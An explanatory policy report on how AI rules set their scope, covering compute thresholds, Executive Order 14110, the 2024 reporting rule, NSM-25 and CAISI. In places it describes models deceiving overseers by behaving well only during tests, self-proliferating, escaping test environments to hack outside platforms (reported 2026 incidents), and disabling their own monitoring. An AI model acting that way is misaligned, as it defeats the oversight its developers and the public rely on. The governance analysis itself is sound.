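# Which dangerous AI capabilities government directives cover

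## The capabilities in question and how a rule can name them

In AI policy, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause severe harm if a person misused it or if the model acted on its own. The standard example is helping an amateur make a pathogen, and another is breaking into computer networks. Since 2023, the United States, several of its states, the European Union, Britain and China have each specified which capabilities concern them. They have done so in a mix of statutes, presidential orders and memoranda, codes of practice, technical frameworks and agreements with companies. Here, "instrument" means any of these documents, and an instrument's "scope" is the set of capabilities, risks and models it covers.

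A rule's scope determines which models' developers have duties under it, which may include running tests, filing reports or guarding the model against theft. If a model is outside the scope, its developer has no duties under that rule, however worrying the model may be. Scope is hard to draft because nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model will turn out to be able to do.

### The list of 2023

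*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out much of the vocabulary that governments now use. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and policy institutes. They wanted developers to test models for the ability to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their table of dangerous capabilities lists nine: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness, and self-proliferation.

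The list is based on expert judgment, not a survey or a scoring exercise. The authors thank the participants of two events in February 2023, an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities. Most capabilities were included because they help someone exert influence or threaten security. A few, such as situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested), were included because they would help a model with its own goals escape oversight. The authors left out skills useful for almost anything, such as browsing the internet, and said the list was not exhaustive.

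They also excluded harms that depend mostly on how AI interacts with the economy and politics, because tests of a single model reveal little about either. They excluded harms from models that do important work badly because ordinary accuracy tests already cover incompetence. A government that adopts the list will also leave out these risks.

### What each capability means

In the term "weapons uplift", uplift means the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other tools and public sources already give. A model that recites a chemistry textbook therefore provides no uplift to a reader who owns the book. The weapons are usually chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes one possible test, in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without a model, and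 testers compare the success rates. If one in ten novices succeeds without the model and three in ten succeed with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Shevlane and colleagues also include what a model does after breaking in, such as choosing its next move and evading detection, and the planting of subtle bugs by a model working as a coding assistant. In a November 2026 lawsuit, for example, California's attorney general alleges that poor safeguards at OpenAI led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to at least 80 other incidents involving OpenAI's autonomous agents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*).

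Persuasion is any shaping of what people believe or do, while harmful manipulation is shaping by deceptive or exploitative means. The difference matters to a drafter because a rule that names persuasion could also cover advertising and election campaigns. Google DeepMind built an early test around a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Political strategy, a separate entry in the 2023 list, is the planning needed to gain influence among many competing actors.

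Long-horizon planning means carrying a task through many dependent steps and adjusting when something goes wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, according to an essay on the Chinese site 53AI. Planning is harmless by itself, but it makes the other capabilities more dangerous, and Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several capabilities at once.

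Self-replication is a model copying itself to other computers and keeping the copies running without human help. The 2023 term, self-proliferation, is broader and covers the whole process of breaking out of the local system, earning money (by online piecework or by ransomware), renting cloud computers, and running many AI systems on them. ARC Evals, a testing team at the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude for these abilities before their wider release. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models left their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Escape is only one step in self-proliferation, and a model that escapes without leaving a running copy behind has not replicated.

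Automated AI research is AI doing some or all of the work of building or improving AI systems. Anthropic reports that since August 2026 Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and taken some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). METR's researchers, whom Anthropic let inspect internal data, found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. They also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Anthropic's summary, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Some instruments use "recursive self-improvement", which can be narrower. The Californian announcement describes a model that can design its own successor without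 human input. Anthropic's present practice is automated AI research but falls short of the Californian description, so a drafter's choice between the two terms can decide whether a rule applies now or later.

Deception of overseers means misleading the people who test, monitor or correct a model. For example, a model might recognise a safety test and behave well until the test ends. This skill combines two entries from the 2023 list, deception and situational awareness. It also makes evidence about other capabilities less reliable, because regulators learn about them mainly from tests. Along with self-replication and planning, it contributes to fears of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Many instruments list loss of control next to capabilities, although it is an outcome.

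### Capability and propensity

Shevlane and colleagues wanted separate tests for a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. During the trials of GPT-4, for instance, ARC had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The exercise showed that GPT-4 was capable of deception, but it could not show how often the model would deceive someone in ordinary use.

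"Model evaluation for extreme risks" offers a rule of thumb that treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals go wrong. The reason for this caution is that a model's propensity to cause harm is much harder to establish than its ability to do so. A tester can show that a model is able to write working attack code by getting it to do so once. To show that the model will not misbehave, the tester would have to cover an enormous range of settings, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

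Anthropic's recent automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fall from 3.19 for its Haiku 5.5 model to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, warned that models have also become more aware of being evaluated. So the lower score could reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

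Capability tests also have a weakness, because failing one is only weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Still, capabilities are easier than intent to write into a rule and check. But a rule based on capabilities will also cover well-behaved models, and their developers can fairly complain that being able to cause harm isn't evidence of intent to do so.

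### Four ways to set scope

A rule can name capabilities, name outcomes, set a compute threshold, or include an open-ended clause.

**Naming capabilities** targets the danger most directly. The rule covers any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, however small or cheap, and excludes even a huge model that cannot. It also lets officials act before anyone is harmed. But the rule has to specify a level of capability, because nearly every language model has some knowledge of chemistry. Developers' own safety frameworks, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them, do this by specifying who gets help (people with basic technical backgrounds) and with what (creating and deploying CBRN weapons). A list of named capabilities misses whatever its drafters did not think of. It can also miss combinations, since a model that is fairly good at hacking, planning and earning money could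 fall below the threshold for each and still be more dangerous than a specialist model that exceeds one.

**Naming outcomes** avoids that problem, because a count of deaths or dollars applies however the harm occurs. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, puts catastrophic risk on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or theft, with chemical and biological weapons among its concerns, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That is far lower than the tens of thousands of deaths in the 2023 paper, but state officials said the hacking of Hugging Face still did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. An intrusion that kills nobody and does little damage can reveal a lot about what a model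 can do, but an outcome test would miss it. Applying the test before an event also requires someone, usually the developer, to forecast the outcome.

The same California law partly covers this gap by also naming a behaviour. It counts a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert safety controls as a reportable incident (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

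**A compute threshold** uses the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training as a stand-in for capability. Engineers estimate the number with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it, or about six in total. The amount of computation is therefore estimated from the number of parameters and tokens, without considering what the model can do. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the threshold of 10²⁵ in the EU's AI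 Act and below the threshold of 10²⁶ in the American executive order of 2023. To reach 10²⁶, the developer would need to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

Defining covered models by their training compute has strengths as well as faults. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate compute before they build a model, that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. No capability test can give a result before the model is built. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the safety duties for high-performance AI in South Korea's AI Basic Act apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, though a draft notice described by another firm, Baker Botts, adds risk-based criteria.

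The link between training compute and capability has weakened. According to the research group Epoch AI, when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining (the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a mass of text) made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and more of it reliably meant a stronger model. Developers now get much of the improvement from later training and from synthetic data, which existing rules often fail to count. They can also use compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try many answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses compute this way. None of the threshold regimes it surveys attaches a duty to compute used after training.

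Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A rule based only on that threshold would leave out some of the world's most capable models. McCandlish blames reliance on the threshold for the failure to cover the Hugging Face incident, while the state attributed it to the bar for reporting incidents. The two explanations are compatible, since Senate Bill 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and only to sufficiently serious incidents.

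Replacing compute with another single measure of training does not obviously help. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to figures IT之家 reports from his article, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but scored much lower on a general capability index (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

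Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, which would cover the missing models and many others. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. The number is most defensible as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it to pick out models that deserve notification duties and closer testing. The test results then help decide which safeguards apply. The Californian report reaches much the same view.

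**An open-ended clause**, such as one covering "other risks", lets a rule cover capabilities that it does not name. The argument for such a clause is that AI has a record of developing capabilities people did not expect. After a run of AI advances in code-breaking in late 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that anyone who expects AI to do only a fixed list of things is reasoning from a bad premise. Shevlane and colleagues made a milder version of the point in 2023, when they listed unknown routes to harm as a limit on any testing programme.

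An open-ended clause specifies no test or capability level. Somebody must decide whether a new ability counts, and a developer with a product to release has an incentive to decide that it does not. Ansari cites a related criticism of the EU's AI Act, that by relying on the broad notion of systemic risk it leaves private companies to define the risk. Such a clause is most useful where a regulator has the staff to notice a new capability and the power to say that the clause applies.

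### Law, directive and pledge

The same wording has different effects in a binding law and in a directive. Binding law puts duties on companies and attaches penalties. Under Senate Bill 53, for example, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A directive tells government agencies what to do, and usually affects companies only through powers those agencies already hold. Governments can issue and revoke directives quickly. A later president revoked the American executive order of 2023, including its threshold of 10²⁶.

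Some documents only recommend rules. In September 2026, Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend new AI safety rules. Their November proposals include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, but the state's lawmakers would have to enact that power before it bound anyone.

A voluntary pledge depends on the company's willingness to keep it, but it can be more specific than any statute, and the company can act on it at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on November 30, 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In the same essay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he argued that only law could secure widespread compliance, since no company's pledge binds its competitors.

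## The US executive order of 2023

In July 2023, before the US government put duties on AI developers, the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven of them. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

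The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find flaws, and to have outside experts do the same. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the subjects this testing had to cover: biological, chemical and radiological risks (such as making weapons easier to design or acquire), help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the effects of giving a model tools or control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. The list omits nuclear weapons, persuasion, deception and AI development, though Shevlane and colleagues had included the last three in their list that May.

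The commitments applied only to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. GPT-4 was therefore exempt, as was any later model less powerful overall than GPT-4, even one unusually skilled in biology. The document contains no compute threshold or test score, and nobody was responsible for deciding what "more powerful overall" meant.

### A definition with three examples

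President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and is 36 pages long. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024), it directs over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 actions. It addresses dangerous capabilities mainly in section 4 and in one definition.

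That definition, in section 3(k), is of a "dual-use foundation model". A model has to meet all of these conditions:

- It learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels).
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It works across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

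Such tasks include making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons; enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets; and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The definition introduces its examples with "such as", so the list is open. The legal test is serious risk to security, the economy, health or safety, so a model could qualify through an ability that none of the examples covers. For instance, officials could have treated a model able to crash a stock exchange as dual-use without waiting for an amendment. But developers could not tell from the definition which other abilities counted or how strong they had to be. Even the examples are imprecise, since the definition gives no numbers for "substantially" or "powerful".

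A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. Together with the wording about easy modification, this means that the definition rests on capability, or what the model could do with its refusals removed, and ignores propensity. That works well for weapons and hacking but less well for evasion of control, because a model that can deceive its overseers is dangerous mainly if it tends to do so.

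### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 used this definition when it directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training activities and plans, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), how they secured both the training and the weights, and the results of red-team tests.

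The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on four subjects: making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use; discovering software vulnerabilities and building exploits for them; using software or tools "to influence real or virtual events"; and self-replication or propagation. These subjects are in the same order as in the July list, which also included bias and chemical and radiological weapons.

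A company therefore had to report a test showing that its model could copy itself to another server, although the definition does not include self-replication as an example. The interim list did not call for tests of whether a model could deceive its overseers, although the definition does include that example.

| Subject | July 2023 commitments: testing list | Order, section 3(k): examples | Order, section 4.2: interim test results |
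|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No |
| Offensive cyber capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of tools | Yes | No | Yes |
| Self-replication | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evasion of human control | No | Yes | No |
| Persuasion | No | No | No |
| Automated AI research | No | No | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | No |

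The reporting duty covered only tests that a company had chosen to run. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to test for self-replication, so a developer that did not test for it had no results to report.

The order also directed the government to build its own tests. Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan tools for evaluating whether models could generate nuclear, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. This list covers weapons more broadly than the one for companies, but it omits self-replication and deception.

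### The thresholds, and a lower one for biology

The reporting duty covered planned models as well as finished ones, so its threshold was based on training compute. Section 4.2(b) made the Commerce Department responsible for setting the technical conditions for reporting and supplied interim ones. The interim conditions covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes or protein sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

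Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the cluster had fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed, and at a third of it the run would take about five weeks.

A separate clause directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used American cloud computers to train a model that might help with malicious hacking. Here too, the order used 10²⁶ training operations as the provisional threshold for identifying such models.

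Section 4.2 does not explain why the threshold is lower for biology. It is probably because specialised biology models need far less compute than general chatbots, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed them. A model that can design a more dangerous virus is a threat even if it can do nothing else. Section 4.4 also named biological weapons as a priority and commissioned a National Academies study that was to cover the risks of generative models trained on biological data.

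A model can exceed the lower figure without meeting the definition. For example, by the formula given earlier, training a model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens of genetic sequence takes about 6 × (5 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²³ operations, enough to require a report. But the model has too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model, and its data are not broad. The interim conditions avoided this problem by applying to "any model" above the figures.

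The order set a separate threshold for biology but not for chemistry. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described how researchers had "inverted" an AI tool for discovering medicines so that it found thousands of potential chemical weapons. A small model trained on chemical structures would have fallen far below the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the biology threshold would not have applied to it.

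Section 4.4 also dealt with obtaining physical DNA, which a model cannot do by itself. The White House science office had 180 days to create a framework for screening purchases of synthetic nucleic acids, a protection that does not depend on anyone identifying the dangerous model first. Agencies that fund life-science research were then to require researchers, as a condition of funding, to buy from suppliers who follow the framework.

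### Persuasion, synthetic content and AI research

Neither the definition nor the reporting duty mentions persuasion. The order's opening lists disinformation as a possible harm, and section 4.5 covers synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video generated or significantly altered by algorithms. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways to trace the origin of content, label and detect synthetic content, and prevent models from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Guidance for federal agencies on labelling their own content was to follow.

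These measures concern the origin of content and do not test how well a model persuades people. A watermark can show that a machine wrote a political leaflet, but readers may believe the leaflet anyway. A chatbot could also talk someone out of voting over several weeks without using a faked image. The phrase about influencing "real or virtual events" might cover a persuasion campaign, but it more naturally describes a model operating software.

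Automated AI research is also missing from both lists. Companies had to report their training plans, but not how much of their research AI was doing. In theory, officials could have used the words "such as" to add this capability once they judged it a serious security risk. The omission would matter much more now than it did in 2023, given how much of this research AI already does.

### The reporting rule of September 2024

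The Commerce Department's first step was a mandatory survey, which its Bureau of Industry and Security sent on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule, published that September, would have required companies to answer such questions regularly.

Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

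Under this proposal, compute alone determined who had to notify the bureau, regardless of a model's capabilities, although the text kept the definition and its three examples. The bureau left biology models to a separate survey, so the quarterly system no longer included the lower threshold. The proposal was broader than many compute rules in that it counted later training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, as well as pretraining.

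Besides the topics in section 4.2 of the order, the bureau's questions would also cover "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The bureau's notice presents this as required by the order, but section 4.2 has no such item. This open-ended clause could have led to questions about persuasion or automated AI research, though only for developers already above the compute threshold.

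The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. It also said that 10²⁶ operations exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use.

Because the Defense Production Act is about supplying the national defence, the bureau argued mainly from the needs of the defence industry. It said that makers of tanks, satellites and security software would want to build these models into their products, so the government had to know who was developing the models, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could tamper with them. Its last argument was that adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons.

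### Objections to the order

Much of the opposition to the order concerned its use of the Defense Production Act. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, identify section 705 of the Act as the main legal basis for the reporting duty. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists doubted that this power extended to the reporting duty. The National Taxpayers Union warned in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that overusing the Act would jeopardise its legitimate use in real crises.

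In *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) set out the legal case in detail. She accepted that section 705 is broadly worded, but the information collected under it must help to administer the Act, and in her reading the Act exists to make sure critical goods are available for national defence. Presidents have used it to speed up the supply of ventilators and vaccines, whereas AI was not in short supply. She expected courts to look for a direct link between the reports and the Act's purposes. They might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute that does not clearly grant it.

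Bullock and colleagues had called two of the public arguments legally dubious: that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI presents no national emergency. But they did not treat the matter as settled. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the government had mostly used section 705 for surveys of particular industries (the last one on AI was in 1994). An article in Lawfare points out that Biden relied on the part of the Act that covers gathering information, not the part that lets a president compel companies to act. That made the order easier to defend. Asking who is training large models is close to an ordinary industry survey, but a permanent duty to report test results on self-replication is less so, and the bureau's argument about tanks and satellites does little to justify that duty.

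Mehra also objected that the order dealt with speculative threats. Some evidence of the weapons threat already existed in 2023. Besides the inverted drug-discovery tool, CNAS cited a system powered by GPT-4 that could plan and carry out scientific experiments, including some involving the synthesis of chemical weapons. These demonstrations by researchers showed what was becoming possible, but not how likely anyone was to do it. On evasion of human control, Mehra's objection was stronger when she made it than it is after the escapes and intrusions of 2026. Uncertainty about a threat is also a fair reason to collect information, and the bureau made roughly this argument when it wrote that reports would help the government determine whether it needed to act.

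Part of Mehra's criticism of the reporting duty is misplaced. She faults the duty for resting on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias, but the passages she quotes come from the general statements of purpose in sections 1 and 2. The duty is set out in section 4.2, which cites national defence and critical infrastructure and does not include bias among the subjects to be tested for.

She called the compute thresholds artificial and argued that they and the disclosure duties would slow American developers in competing with China. The bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee, which is very little for companies of this size.

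The more serious problem is that compute is a poor proxy for capability, as described earlier. The order allowed for this by making the figure provisional and directing Commerce to update the conditions regularly. But nearly a year later, the bureau proposed the same figure.

### Revocation and what survived

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as one of 78 items. Its opening statement of purpose criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, and does not mention AI. Another order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), instructed White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

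The reporting requirements ended with the order, as Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* records. Commerce had not finalised its rule, so no regulation kept them in force. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* found that Congress had passed no law creating broad powers over AI, and that the federal government's focus appeared to be shifting from AI safety to security.

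Much of the other work outlasted the order because, as The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* notes, agencies had already completed a large share of their tasks, including developing safety principles. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up to test models, also continued, and in 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The revocation did not release companies from their July 2023 commitments, which they had said they intended to keep until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, although nobody could enforce those commitments.

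Export law briefly continued to use compute thresholds. Five days before the revocation, the Commerce Department had issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of models above a compute threshold. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes this threshold as the same kind of proxy that Biden's order had used. The Bureau of Industry and Security later announced that the department was rescinding the rule.

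Biden's use of the Defense Production Act still has legal consequences. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, and according to the Lawfare article, the 2023 order made it harder for the company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. Trump informed Congress in March 2025 that the 2015 national emergency over malicious hacking, on which the order's cloud provisions relied, also remained in effect.

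Section 4.8 of the order called for a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden issued in October 2024. Trump did not revoke the memorandum when he revoked the order, but he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

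## The US national security memoranda of 2024 and 2026

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed the memorandum that section 4.8 had called for. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, instructs agencies and puts no duties on companies. Much of it concerns how the military and intelligence services should obtain and use AI. Section 3.3 covers the dangers of advanced models in general, including models the government never buys, and contains a new list of capabilities to test for.

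The memorandum also has a classified annex on other sensitive issues, such as countering adversaries' use of AI, so the public list may leave out some of the administration's concerns.

### The tests in section 3.3

Section 3.3 made the AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. The institute had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) before their public release. The tests had to assess whether a model could:

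- aid offensive cyber operations;
- accelerate the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities;
- give rise to other risks that the institute identified.

The institute was to share its findings with the developer, the president's national security adviser and other agencies. It also had to report to the president at least once a year on what the tests had found, whether any fixes had worked and whether the testing methods were good enough.

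The clearest addition to the 2023 order's lists is the automated development of other models. The wording covers only models that can hack or help make weapons, so it is narrower than automated AI research as a whole. An AI system that designs a better film recommender would be outside it. This limit has little effect at the frontier, where any new general-purpose model is likely to have some hacking ability, so a model that could build its own successor would almost certainly count.

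Autonomous malicious behaviour is only partly new. The order had named evasion of human control in its definition and self-replication in its interim testing list. The memorandum names neither, but its broader phrase can cover both, as well as other conduct, such as an AI agent running a fraud by itself. "Malicious" is an awkward word because it suggests intent. If a model switches off its own monitoring because the monitoring slows it down, that is dangerous, but testers could reasonably disagree about whether it is malicious.

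The list still does not include persuasion. It also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, but only because the memorandum assigned those risks to the Department of Energy.

The open-ended item is better designed than the "such as" in the 2023 definition, which left developers to guess what else counted. Here a named body with technical staff decides. Its decision has limited consequences, however, because the institute could only ask a developer for access to a model. The memorandum made the tests "subject to private sector cooperation", and section 3.3 gives no power to delay a release. The section also sets no compute threshold, but a voluntary programme doesn't need one because no company has to work out in advance whether it must comply.

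A separate request gave the institute the same 180 days to issue guidance for developers on measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, on testing safeguards, and on "societal risks" such as the misuse of models to harass or impersonate people. It makes sense to keep harassment and impersonation out of the capability tests, because nearly any model that writes fluently can produce a threatening message or imitate someone's style. Officials would learn very little from testing for this ability, but guidance on safeguards might help. Section 3.3 also said that voluntary testing should address risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights where appropriate.

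### Which agency tested what

The memorandum divided the rest of the testing among agencies by subject, based on their expertise and the classified information they already held. For example, an examiner has to know the correct answer to judge whether a model gives useful advice on building a nuclear weapon, and much of that knowledge is classified.

| Subject | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
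|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber capability | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Department of Energy |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute plan them; Energy runs a pilot; Homeland Security advises |
| Autonomous malicious behaviour | AI Safety Institute | No agency named |
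| Automated development of dangerous models | AI Safety Institute | No agency named |

The NSA and the Department of Energy each had 120 days to build up their testing. The department then had to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Its testers were to examine the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is brief further training that can strengthen particular skills. Testing both versions gives some idea of what someone who stole the model could do with it.

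Biological and chemical testing involved more agencies and moved more slowly. Homeland Security supplied threat information and helped interpret results, but it did not lead the tests. The agencies had 210 days to plan classified evaluations, and the plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the work for offensive weapons development. Someone could make that mistake because a government laboratory that checks whether an AI-written pathogen recipe works is doing much of what a weapons laboratory would do.

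The memorandum also covered specialised science models. The 2023 order had covered these only in biology and only above a compute threshold. Agencies that released their own dual-use models trained largely on biological or chemical data had to follow the institute's safety guidance where feasible. The National Science Foundation was to bring universities and publishers together to write voluntary standards for publishing such models and their data.

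Because the work was divided by expertise, hacking and weapons each had at least two government bodies responsible for them. Autonomy and automated AI development were assigned to only one small office, at least in the public text, because no older department had experience with them. Whether federal testing covered them therefore depended on that office's remit.

All the testing deadlines fell after Biden left office. The earliest, for the NSA and the Department of Energy, was February 21, 2025, a month into Trump's second term.

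### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, on June 3, 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that censorship and regulation had for too long been "used under the guise of national security".

CAISI kept much of the old remit. It remained industry's main point of contact in government, and it would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. The Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's memorandum had given the institute the same three subjects for its permanent testing programme, plus "system autonomy". Lutnick's statement does not mention autonomy or models that build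 other models.

The words "such as" leave room for both subjects, but "demonstrable" makes them harder to include. Officials often need a test to find out whether a risk is real. If they must demonstrate a risk before they may focus on it, they will tend to test for dangers that people already understand.

Lutnick added tasks related to foreign competition. CAISI would evaluate adversaries' AI systems, check them for backdoors (hidden ways of taking control) and other covert behaviour, and assess the state of international competition. It would also represent American interests against what he called burdensome foreign regulation.

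The administration's AI Action Plan followed on July 23, 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces its text. The plan recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. This restored the nuclear and radiological risks missing from Lutnick's examples and added explosives. The plan argues that the risks in American models are likely to preview what the country's adversaries will soon have, because the United States leads in AI.

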